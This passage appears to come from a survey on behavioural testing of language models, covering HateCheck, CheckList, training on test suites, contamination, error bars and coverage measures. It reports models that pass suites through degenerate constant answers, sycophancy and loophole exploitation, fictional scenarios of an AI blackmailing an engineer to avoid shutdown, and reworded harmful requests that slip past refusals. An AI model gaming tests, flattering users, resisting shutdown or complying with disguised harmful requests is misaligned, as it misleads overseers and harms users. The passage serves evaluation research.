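Some of the new mistakes come from gaps in the suite. One harmless tweet asks for a scholarship, with a space between the letters of each word. A model gave it a 98.46% probability of being "not hateful" before training on HateCheck and 1.39% afterward. All of HateCheck's misspelled cases are hateful, including those with spaces inside words, so the model had apparently learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. HateCheck's contrast pairs expose detectors that react only to group names or negative words, but the suite has no harmless misspellings to expose detectors that react only to spelling.

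The training also corrected some errors. The probability of "hateful" for a tweet calling men disgusting rose from 21.35% to 98.42%, although men are not among HateCheck's target groups. Luz de Araujo and Roth take this as evidence that the training carries over to new groups. But the tweet's wording is close to HateCheck's template "{GROUP} are disgusting", so the result may be weak evidence about hate expressed in other ways.

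### A loss for each type of test

In 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth extended the analysis to all three test types with a method called BELUGA. They applied it to BERT models and the CheckList suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants. The learning algorithm adjusts the model to reduce it. BELUGA uses a different loss for each test type, written here in the notation introduced earlier:

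- **Minimum functionality tests:** −log ŷ[y], the usual loss for labeled examples. It is low when the model gives the right label a high probability.
- **Invariance tests:** −Σ ŷ₀[k] · log ŷ<sub>i</sub>[k], summed over the labels k. For a given original prediction, it is lowest when the edited text gets the same probabilities.
- **Directional tests:** −log(1 − ε), where ε is the size of the movement in the wrong direction. If confidence should not rise but goes from 0.70 to 0.80, ε is 0.10 and the loss is about 0.11. If confidence stays the same or falls, the loss is zero.

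Directional tests with a target label, such as those for duplicate questions, use the same loss as minimum functionality tests. The model learned little from the sentiment tests that only compare probabilities, because its answers were nearly certain, which kept the loss on those tests close to zero from the start.

A less obvious weakness of the invariance loss is that it rewards certainty as well as consistency, whether or not the answer is right. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original text and 0.6 for the edited one, the loss is 0.55. It falls to 0.33 if both probabilities are 0.9, and to 0.06 if both are 0.99.

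### Four ways to train

BELUGA compares four training setups. "Ordinary data" in the table means the movie reviews, Quora questions or SQuAD passages that the model would normally learn from. The scores are percentages on held-out ordinary data. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a correct one.

| Training | Movie reviews, accuracy | Quora questions, accuracy | SQuAD, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
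| Ordinary data only | 91.74 | 91.28 | 84.58 |
| Ordinary data, then tests | 82.34 | 89.36 | 3.82 |
| Ordinary data and tests mixed | 91.28 | 91.87 | 85.45 |
| Ordinary data, then the mixture | 90.83 | 91.79 | 83.41 |

Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a reading comprehension model using standard training and seven techniques meant to help models generalize. When the second step used only tests, exact match fell below 4% with five of these eight methods but stayed above 83% with the other three, one of which changed only the model's final layer. Mixing ordinary data into the second step prevented the sharp drops.

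To compare models, BELUGA combines the average pass rate s<sub>T</sub> with the score on ordinary data s<sub>iid</sub> in a harmonic mean:

G = 2 · s<sub>T</sub> · s<sub>iid</sub> / (s<sub>T</sub> + s<sub>iid</sub>)

G is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low. The collapsed reading model passed roughly 90% of the tests, but its G is 7.33. A simple average of its two scores would be about 47.

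### How far do the gains extend?

The next table shows G for models trained on ordinary data and then on the mixture, without any special technique. The columns differ in which test data the developers left out of training.

| Task | No training on tests | Same functionalities, new cases | Unseen functionalities | Unseen classes | Unseen test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 93.92 | 90.04 | 80.35 | 71.93 |
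| Duplicate questions | 74.70 | 94.25 | 79.16 | 75.89 | 75.27 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.58 | 89.82 | 68.17 | 63.54 | 62.94 |

A developer who tested only on new cases of the same functionalities would report a gain of about 20 points on every task. For duplicate questions and reading comprehension, most of that gain disappears on unseen functionalities. On unseen classes, the reading comprehension model scores lower than one that never trained on the tests.

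The pattern holds across all 24 combinations of training setup and technique. For sentiment, average G fell from 85.97 on unseen functionalities to 78.15 on unseen classes and 69.54 on unseen test types. On unseen classes, 20 of the 24 combinations improved significantly for sentiment, seven for duplicate questions and none for reading comprehension.

Training on one functionality can improve or worsen a model's performance on a related one. Reading comprehension models got better at possessive pronouns after training on personal pronouns and on "the former" and "the latter", but rarely improved without these related cases. In duplicate question detection, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but swapping the names in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" produces a different question. The templates are almost identical, but the labels are opposite. A model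 trained on only one of these two tests can learn to give every such pair the same label, and then it fails the other test completely and does worse on it than a model trained on neither.

There is little reason for practice with negation to help with typos, so a lack of improvement on an unseen class is not a fault in itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) therefore requires the benchmark used to check a fix to involve the same underlying cause as the one used to develop it, but with different scenarios, data or task formats. The declines in BELUGA are the worrying results, because they mean that training on the tests made the model worse at something else.

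Luz de Araujo and Roth do not recommend training on behavioral tests with the techniques they studied. Their results suggest that a developer who does so anyway would do better to mix in ordinary data and report scores on functionalities left out of training.

### How a model can pass by giving up

A degenerate solution is a way of passing tests without doing the task, such as giving the same answer to every input, which passes every invariance test. When Luz de Araujo and Roth left minimum functionality tests out of the second step, their sentiment model learned something close to this.

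| Texts | Actually negative | Labeled negative by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 47.25% | 95.18% |
| Minimum functionality tests | 43.42% | 0.29% |

The model had learned to label all movie reviews "negative" and to label all the test sentences "positive". Most of the test sentences are about airlines, and an edit almost never turns an airline sentence into a movie review, so giving each group its own constant label doesn't hurt the model's score on invariance tests.

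The reading comprehension models learned a similar solution even though their training included minimum functionality tests. Some answered invariance tests with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, yet were nearly perfect on the minimum functionality tests. The two kinds of test are easy to tell apart because invariance tests use real Wikipedia passages, while minimum functionality tests use a few short template sentences. Ordinary SQuAD questions also come with Wikipedia passages, so the models gave them the same useless answers. That is how a model could pass about 90% of the suite while getting less than 4% of ordinary questions right.

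The duplicate-question model did not collapse into giving the same answer to every input when trained without minimum functionality tests. Its directional tests have target labels, so a constant answer fails many of them.

### Invariance training in larger models

Newer methods prevent constant answers by fixing the target in advance. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, recorded GPT-3.5's answers to ordinary questions. They then added a misleading cue to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and trained the model to give its original response. Like an invariance test, this needs no labels, but a model that gave every question the same answer would do badly.

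The training used only the cue in the first row below. Most figures show the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the swapped order, they show how often the model changed its answer. The control model received extra training on its own answers to questions without cues.

| Cue | Original | Control | Invariance training |
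|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two answers to compare appear in swapped order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight unseen cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The improvement extended to most unseen cues, but not to changes in the order of the answers. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because swapping them adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

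In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues used the same method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. The method made the models less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test.

The original answers must be good, however, because the method trains the model to repeat them. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models they had trained on examples of confirming users' correct arithmetic answers. As a side effect, these models had also started to confirm wrong answers. The method raised the rate at which they did so by 10 percentage points on average, though the rate fell in about a third of the runs. A variant that matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers raised the rate by 18.8 points.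 Both methods greatly reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove erratic faults and strengthen stable ones.

### Training on test-like cases in 2026

Developers of current models face the same dilemma with tests of harmful behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI system could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

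Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because developers lose a way to detect the problem without having solved it. Training on conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma improved the test score as much as a dataset 28 times its size, and gave better audit results. The data less similar to the test thus produced the more general improvement, although the advice and the near-copies also differed in how carefully the researchers had revised them.

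### Stating the expected behavior in the prompt

Developers can also tell a language model the rules instead of training it on examples. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, wrote one instruction for each of 144 functionalities in HateCheck and the three CheckList suites. One instruction was that typos in a question do not affect the answer. They added all the instructions for a task to the prompt and tested seven models.

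The table shows G averaged over all the tasks. Both prompts include a few labeled examples of the task.

| Model | Parameters | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 80 million | 38.28 | 38.17 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 250 million | 56.60 | 55.00 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 780 million | 60.66 | 59.96 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 3 billion | 64.11 | 65.28 |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 47.09 | 48.71 |
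| Flan-T5 XXL | 11 billion | 64.89 | 66.23 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Not disclosed | 59.62 | 60.91 |

The instructions slightly lowered the scores of the three smallest models and raised those of the others by one or two points. The effect also varied by task. ChatGPT's G rose from 77.30 to 80.13 on duplicate questions but fell from 91.32 to 89.35 on sentiment. Asking ChatGPT to name the relevant rule and explain its reasoning before answering lowered its average from 60.91 to 50.88.

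To check for overfitting, Luz de Araujo and Roth removed the instruction that applied to each test case, and then all the instructions for its class. This made little difference. For Flan-T5 XXL on sentiment, G was 87.05 with every instruction, 85.73 without the relevant one and 85.74 without any for its class. They see this as a sign that the benefits extend to behaviors the prompt does not mention. It may also mean that individual instructions have little effect, since a model that ignored the relevant instruction would score the same without it.

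The instructions helped most with conventions, such as when to answer "neutral" or whether to ignore an irrelevant introduction to a question, and did the most harm on negation, antonyms and pronouns. This makes sense, because a prompt can explain what the tester wants, but a rule about pronouns isn't enough for a model that can't work out what a pronoun refers to. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones follow long instructions much better.

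### Have public suites entered training data?

Developers can also train a model on a test suite by accident, because they collect training text from the internet. Röttger and colleagues posted the final HateCheck data on the public site Hugging Face in February 2022. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that most, if not all, public evaluation sets with fixed answers eventually enter commonly used training collections.

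Outsiders usually can't check whether a particular model was trained on a particular test. When Zheng and colleagues built HateModerate, they removed examples that overlapped with the known training data of one public model, but they couldn't do this for OpenAI's service or Perspective, whose training data are not public. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists more than 20 evaluation sets for GPT-3, including a version of SQuAD, but neither CheckList nor HateCheck. This doesn't rule out contamination in later models, because GPT-3 dates from the year both suites first appeared.

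The evidence therefore shows that models were exposed to HateCheck, but not that the exposure affected their scores. In Wang and Song's tests, four models from 2026 all gave the wrong answer on the same 26 HateCheck cases. This counts against simple memorization, because models that had memorized the labels would have got those cases right. Partial memorization could still have raised their scores on other cases.

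There is better evidence for IFEval, a benchmark with 25 templates for instructions that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 used IFEval's categories of instruction to generate training data. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on 58 new kinds of instruction.

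Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the 25 templates. But their new instructions are also deliberately difficult (one requires two statements for every question), so part of the gap probably comes from difficulty rather than overfitting.

One of their training experiments avoids this problem by keeping the templates the same and changing only the numbers. For example, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on different numbers consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

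## What does a high pass rate show?

If a hate speech detector flags "No {GROUP} deserves to die", the test has revealed a weakness, provided the sentence's non-hateful label is correct. A pass shows much less, because the detector may have handled the negation correctly or, like SiftNinja, may flag almost nothing.

Röttger and colleagues write that a good result on a functional test shows only that one particular weakness did not appear, not that the model has a general strength. They call this limit negative predictive power and note that every finite test set has it to some extent. They would consider it a misuse of HateCheck to make broad claims about a detector because it scored well.

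### Different ways to average

Of HateCheck's 3,728 cases, 68.8% are hateful, so a program that labeled every text "hateful" would score 68.8%, more than either BERT model. The table compares this program, and one that always answers "not hateful", with the four detectors from the original study. The first column of scores shows the published accuracy over all cases. The others show averages calculated from the published results, with equal weight given to each of the 29 functionalities, each of the 11 classes, or each of the two labels.

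| Detector | By case | By functionality | By class | By label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-D | 63.2 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 55.8 |
| BERT-F | 60.2 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| Perspective | 76.6 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 68.9 |
| SiftNinja | 33.2 | 36.6 | 40.0 | 47.8 |
| Always "hateful" | 68.8 | 62.1 | 57.6 | 50.0 |
| Always "not hateful" | 31.2 | 37.9 | 42.4 | 50.0 |

BERT-D scores higher than BERT-F in three columns and lower in the fourth. It correctly classified more of the hateful texts (75.5% against 65.5%) but fewer of the harmless ones (36.0% against 48.5%). BERT-D scores higher overall when hateful cases make up more than about 56% of the total weight. SiftNinja scores slightly lower than always answering "not hateful" in every column except the first.

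Averaging by functionality stops large groups of cases from dominating, but the result then depends on how finely the test suite divides the task. Five of HateCheck's 29 functionalities are kinds of misspelling, on which BERT-D leads by about ten points. Counting them as one functionality would shrink BERT-D's overall lead from 2.1 points to 0.8. The combined score G has the same problem because it uses this kind of average.

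An average can also hide complete failure on one functionality. A detector that got every negated-hate case wrong and every other case right would average 96.6% across functionalities.

Any choice of weighting implies a judgment about which errors matter more. Averaging by label at least makes it easy to compare the model with a constant answer, because any constant answer scores 50%. With the other averages, a tester should publish the best constant answer's score next to the model's.

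### How much evidence is in a thousand cases?

A pass rate is an estimate, because the tester could have written other cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from all the questions it might have contained. If the cases are independent, the standard error of a pass rate *p* from *n* cases is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% range is about 1.96 standard errors either side. For a pass rate of 90% on 1,000 cases, that is 1.9 percentage points in each direction.

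Cases from one template are not independent. If a model passes "I didn't love the food", it will probably pass "I didn't love the flight". Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlated results on related questions. In tests of Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the unclustered one, so DROP's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, reports that most published evaluations still give no error bars.

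Survey statisticians have a simple formula for the size of this effect. Suppose each template produces *m* cases, and let ρ be the correlation between results on two cases from the same template. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always passes or fails both. The effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 cases from 10 templates and an assumed ρ of 0.5, this gives 1,000 / 50.5, or about 20.

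If the model passes every case, the standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The last column below shows how high the true failure rate *q* could be before a perfect result became unlikely. Each limit is the value of *q* at which the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases, (1 − q)ⁿ, is 5%, with the effective sample size as *n*.

| Templates | Cases per template | Total cases | Effective sample | Highest plausible failure rate |
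|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 14% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 14% |

A tester gains a great deal by writing more templates and very little by adding words to the same ten. The limits depend on the assumed correlation, ρ. If ρ were 0.1, ten templates of 100 cases each would give an effective sample of 92 and a limit of 3.2%. A tester can't estimate ρ from a perfect result, because there are no failures to compare.

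HateCheck is less repetitive than this example. Perspective passed all 140 cases of hate with profanity, which appear to come from 20 templates with seven target groups each. If the cases were independent, this result would rule out failure rates above 2.1%. If results within a template have a correlation ρ of 0.5, it rules out only rates above 8.2%.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they treat the templates as a random sample of the ways people might write such a sentence. But a tester chooses the templates, and Bhatt and colleagues found that different testers' templates can give very different failure rates.

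### Evidence that similar cases fail together

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured a related effect by training the same models ten times, from different random starting points, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The next table shows how much BERT's accuracy varied between runs, as a standard deviation in percentage points. The last column shows how much it would have varied if the predictions had changed independently of each other.

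| Test set | Source of sentences | Actual variation | Variation if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary held-out data | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| EQUATE, natural part | Real texts | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| EQUATE, synthetic part | Controlled artificial tests | 3.47 | 0.31 |
| HANS | Templates | 1.51 | 0.10 |

On the two artificial sets, nearly all the variation came from groups of predictions that changed together. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations for HANS, its templates showed up as blocks.

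Results can also be correlated across templates. The most strongly linked pair in HANS has different structures and opposite labels. One sentence begins "Though the author encouraged the lawyer" and the other "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager". Their published covariance, 0.278, is the largest that ten runs can produce, so BERT apparently got both right in the same five runs and both wrong in the other five. Counting templates may therefore still overstate how much independent evidence there is.

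Because of this correlation between training runs, a developer who retrains a model on the same data could get a noticeably different pass rate on a templated test. The ρ in the earlier formula is a separate correlation, which concerns a single model. On another artificial test set, about numbers, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by ten points. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting several runs and building more varied test sets. Röttger and colleagues cite this work as their reason for varying the vocabulary and sentence structure within each HateCheck functionality.

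### Code coverage and neuron coverage

A large and varied suite can still leave out something important. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that CheckList's sentiment suite tests whether changing a person's name affects the output, but has no such test for the names of organizations. A model could pass every test and still wrongly change its prediction when one company's name is swapped for another.

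Programmers often look for gaps in their tests by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. If no test reaches a line, the tests can't reveal a bug in it. Code coverage doesn't work for finding gaps in tests of neural networks, because their code mostly performs the same arithmetic on every input, and what they have learned is stored in numbers. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested.

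They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small unit of the network that combines its inputs into one output number. For a set of test inputs *T* and a threshold *t*,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

A single input ran all the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues describe a network that distinguishes faces from cars, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to red. Ordinary test pictures rarely activate both, so they would not reveal that the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so one picture of a face and another of a red car would cover both neurons without testing the combination.

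Later evidence suggests that higher neuron coverage doesn't make a better test suite. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 suites of altered images for eight networks and checked whether suites with higher coverage caused more wrong answers. Of 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn against generating tests to maximize coverage, though they don't call the measure useless. They add that others have similar doubts about code coverage in ordinary software.

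Their networks classified images or steered cars, so the result may not carry over to language. Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to BERT and RoBERTa in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*. Their version divides the range of each internal value into bins and counts how many bins a test suite reaches, ignoring words that matter little for the task. They then went through CheckList cases one at a time and discarded any that did not raise coverage. For instance, after "I liked the cabin crew", the cases "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft" added no coverage.

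This removed 64% of the cases on average, and the remaining cases had a higher failure rate. It removed over 80% of the cases in some tests, such as those that change locations or numbers, but only 10% in typo tests. This supports the view that many templated cases repeat one another.

Neuron coverage seems more useful for removing repetitive tests than for judging whether a suite is complete. It requires access to a model's internal values, so outsiders can't calculate it for a closed commercial service. It also doesn't identify which behaviors the suite is missing. Researchers still debate its value, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a later coverage measure. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes using such measures on modern language models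 as largely unexplored.

### Coverage of documented claims

Another approach is to list what a model is supposed to do and check how much of the list the tests cover. Developers of large language models publish system cards, which describe a model's behavior, limitations and test results. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as specifications, looking for claims about self-harm and mental health, violent or harmful content, and bias.

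One study identified 56 claims. Outsiders could test 29 of them by prompting the model, but most of the other 27 concern internal behavior or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat. The researchers selected 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a standard benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and judged which claims each request tested. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had at least one relevant request. The two models tested each refused more than 95% of the requests, but this high pass rate provides no evidence about the 39 claims that none of the requests tested.

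A relevant request also needs the right oracle, the rule for deciding whether a response counts against the claim. If a card says that a model occasionally complies with harmful requests, an example of compliance is consistent with that claim. The researchers judged that a failure to refuse would count against 11 of the claims, and 9 of those had relevant requests.

Moshood and colleagues then automatically varied the wording of the requests and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with a variant. Three automated classifiers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 312 such cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them.

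Most of the false alarms occurred because the variant was no longer a harmful request or the model had not really complied. In a sample of all the variants, 89% kept the original harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged ones clearly did. Faulty edits therefore inflate the number of reported failures, as wrong labels do in generated suites.

The 19 confirmed failures contradicted 6 of the 9 claims. The researchers report "no counterexample observed" for the other three rather than calling them verified, which applies the idea of negative predictive power. The reviewers did not check responses that the classifiers had labeled as refusals, so they may have missed further failures.

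The count of six is less certain than the 19 failures. The researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict (Fleiss' kappa of 0.457). They also read one claim broadly, applying it to requests for offensive content although it comes from a discussion of a question-answering test for bias. And a claim that a model usually refuses would still be true if the model failed to refuse a few times. Even so, the method reveals untested claims that a benchmark's overall score would not show.

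### Do suite scores predict failures in use?

The most direct evidence comes from hate speech detection. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets chosen at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They ran public detectors on these tweets and, for six of the languages, on HateCheck.

Average precision is high when a detector gives hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones. It averaged 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the tweets. These figures exaggerate the difference in performance, because scoring texts at random would give an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts. That share is about 69% for the English HateCheck but averages 0.7% for the tweets.

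The detectors still did badly on the tweets. No detector could catch most of the hateful tweets without at least half of its flags being wrong. In most of the languages and countries, moderators who reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones.

A suite might still predict which detector will do best. The table shows average precision in two of the languages.

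| Detector | HateCheck, English | Tweets, English | HateCheck, Spanish | Tweets, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 95.1 | 10.1 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 88.5 | 4.6 | 84.9 | 7.2 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion parameters) | 87.4 | 3.5 | 85.3 | 7.6 |
| Best open hate speech model | 82.2 | 9.0 | 82.3 | 11.6 |

In all six languages, the detector that did best on HateCheck also did best on the tweets. The rest of the ranking was less consistent. In English and Spanish, the specialized open model came last on HateCheck but second on the tweets. Its scores are the best from up to five models, which may make it look better than it is. Only about 80 of the 20,000 English tweets were hateful, so small differences there could be due to chance. These results suggest that a suite can help people choose between detectors but can't show how well the chosen one will work.

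HateCheck also covers some of the kinds of error. Many of the highest-scoring harmless tweets mentioned someone else's hate speech, much like the counter-speech cases that detectors fail in the suite. Insults and profanity that were not hate speech made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. HateCheck also tests whether detectors mistake such language for hate speech, but it can't show how often that mistake will matter. On Twitter, offensive posts were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language.

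None of HateCheck's seven target groups is political, but political hate made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German tweets, and detectors missed it disproportionately often in 10 of the 12 samples. The two projects also define hate differently. Tonneau and colleagues count "Greens are vermin" as hateful, while HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group. A detector that followed HateCheck's definition perfectly would therefore miss much of what the annotators in Tonneau and colleagues' project called hate. A platform that prohibits attacks on political groups would have to write its own tests for them.

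## Do template tests still find failures in large language models?

Template tests still find failures, but the results depend on the model and on what counts as a failure. A model can pass simple labeled tests and still change its answers after an irrelevant edit to the input, and some of the changes a test reports are not model errors. Results for GPT-4 from 2023 are also weak evidence about models released in 2026.

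### Simple labeled tests

The largest models now pass most easy cases. The best models of 2026, for example, get nearly all of HateCheck right. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives in competition mathematics problems, as in "the not not least not not prime". The two negations cancel, so the answer stays the same. All eight models tested, from a 7-billion-parameter open model to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, handled this edit and similar word substitutions relatively well.

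Small models still fail on negation. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, tested 21 open models with up to 9.7 billion parameters that return a probability for each answer on a fixed list. One test puts a yes/no question and its negation to the model. If *p* and *p′* are the probabilities of "yes" for the two questions, the model passes when

|p + p′ − 1| ≤ 0.05.

With the template "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", the models passed 7% of the tests on average. In 87% of the failures, both probabilities were on the same side of one half, so the model in effect answered "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. The models therefore contradicted themselves in about 81% of all these tests. With negations in more natural wording, they passed 42% of the tests and contradicted themselves in about 30%, so the awkward template explains only part of the problem.

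A large model can also do worse than a small one from the same developer. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) includes a test in which an edit makes a short program crash, and the model has to predict the exact error. GPT-5 Nano was right in 72% of cases, while the much larger GPT-5.2 was right in 15%. Gemini 3 Pro was right in 49%.

### Thirty-six relations on three models

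The largest study of metamorphic relations on language models tested models from 2023 and 2024. METAL, an earlier framework by Hyun, Guo and Babar, applied 13 relations to three language models on six tasks. According to Cho and colleagues, METAL's developers did not check by hand how many of the reported failures were genuine.

From the 44 papers in their literature search, Cho and colleagues collected 191 different relations for 24 tasks. Most require the output to stay equivalent after an edit. They implemented 36 of the relations in a free tool, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, describe in more detail. They then tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model, on four tasks:

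- question answering from a passage
- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- sentiment analysis, with a numerical score
- relation extraction, which means naming the relation between two people or things in a text

The researchers drew 1,000 random inputs for each task. Ordinary code made the simple edits, such as typos and extra spaces, and Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases and other complex edits. The tests covered about 561,000 groups, each with an original input and its edited versions. A small language model scored the similarity of free-text answers. Answers scoring above 0.8 counted as equivalent, and those scoring below 0.4 counted as different.

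The average failure rate was 18%. GPT-4 failed 14% of the time, Llama 18% and Hermes 21%. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The 80% rate came from swapping two entities whose relation is not symmetric, which should reverse that relation.

The datasets also had labels, so Cho and colleagues could check whether the original answer was right.

| Task | Failure rate | Test failed, original answer right | Test passed, original answer wrong |
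|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 9% | 21% |
| Natural language inference | 17% | 13% | 23% |
| Sentiment analysis | 25% | 22% | 13% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | 4% | 57% |

In about 11% of groups, on average, the original answer was right but the test failed, revealing faults that a labeled test of the original input would have missed. In about 27%, the original answer was wrong but the test passed. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the test failed, so the relations caught only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. A model that makes a mistake on one input often repeats it on a slightly different one.

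The 27% is probably too high, though. According to the labels, the models got 87% of the original relation extraction questions wrong, which is hard to believe. The dataset lists several possible relations for each input, but the researchers picked one at random as the label, so a model could be marked wrong for giving another that was just as true. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

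### How many of the failures are real?

To check whether the reported failures were genuine, three of the researchers read a sample of them, with three failures for each combination of model, task and relation. Their paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place, with about 60% genuine, and as 967 in another, with 62% genuine. The sample gave rare failures the same weight as common ones, so neither percentage is the share of genuine failures among all those the tool reported.

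Cho and colleagues give this example of a genuine failure. They told GPT-4o that the area where a glacier forms is a cirque, then asked which geological features glaciers form. The text doesn't answer the question, and GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". After the tool added random spaces, GPT-4o replied "cirque".

The edits themselves were the most common cause of false alarms. Some changed too much, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul" and left a question about the capital of Chile too garbled to be a fair test. Other edits were too small to change the answer in tests that expected it to change. A relation can also suit one task but not another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about a building leaves the answer the same, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a review may reasonably raise its sentiment score.

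Comparing the outputs caused most of the other false alarms. In question answering, 31% of false alarms occurred because the similarity score marked two replies as different when both meant "unknown". In relation extraction, 24% occurred because the model gave two different but correct relations. Natural language inference has only three possible answers, so it had no false alarms of this kind.

The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. Earlier studies of other language systems reported 0% to 57%, so the problem does not seem much worse with large language models. More recent tests can still produce many false alarms, as Moshood and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

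Tests with known answers and carefully limited edits avoid much of this. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other edits to standard benchmark questions. A language model judged that 99.8% of the sampled cases kept all the information needed to answer, and human annotators checked the riskiest edits. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a suite that includes an edited question only if the numbers and the correct answer are unchanged and it passes a further validity check.

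Even a genuine failure can be hard to fix. A failed unit test points a programmer to a particular piece of code, but *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that the cause of a language model's failure may be spread across billions of parameters. A developer can change the prompt or filter the outputs without finding the cause.

### Would the answer have changed anyway?

A language model's outputs are often partly random, so a tester who runs the original and edited inputs only once each can mistake random variation for an effect of the edit.

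*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how often this would happen with recent models. It reports how often the models solved programming tasks in engineering simulation at least once in three tries with the same prompt, and how often they solved them all three times.

If a model solves a task with probability *p*, three tries give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p), and two tries disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The last column is therefore two-thirds of the difference between the first two columns.

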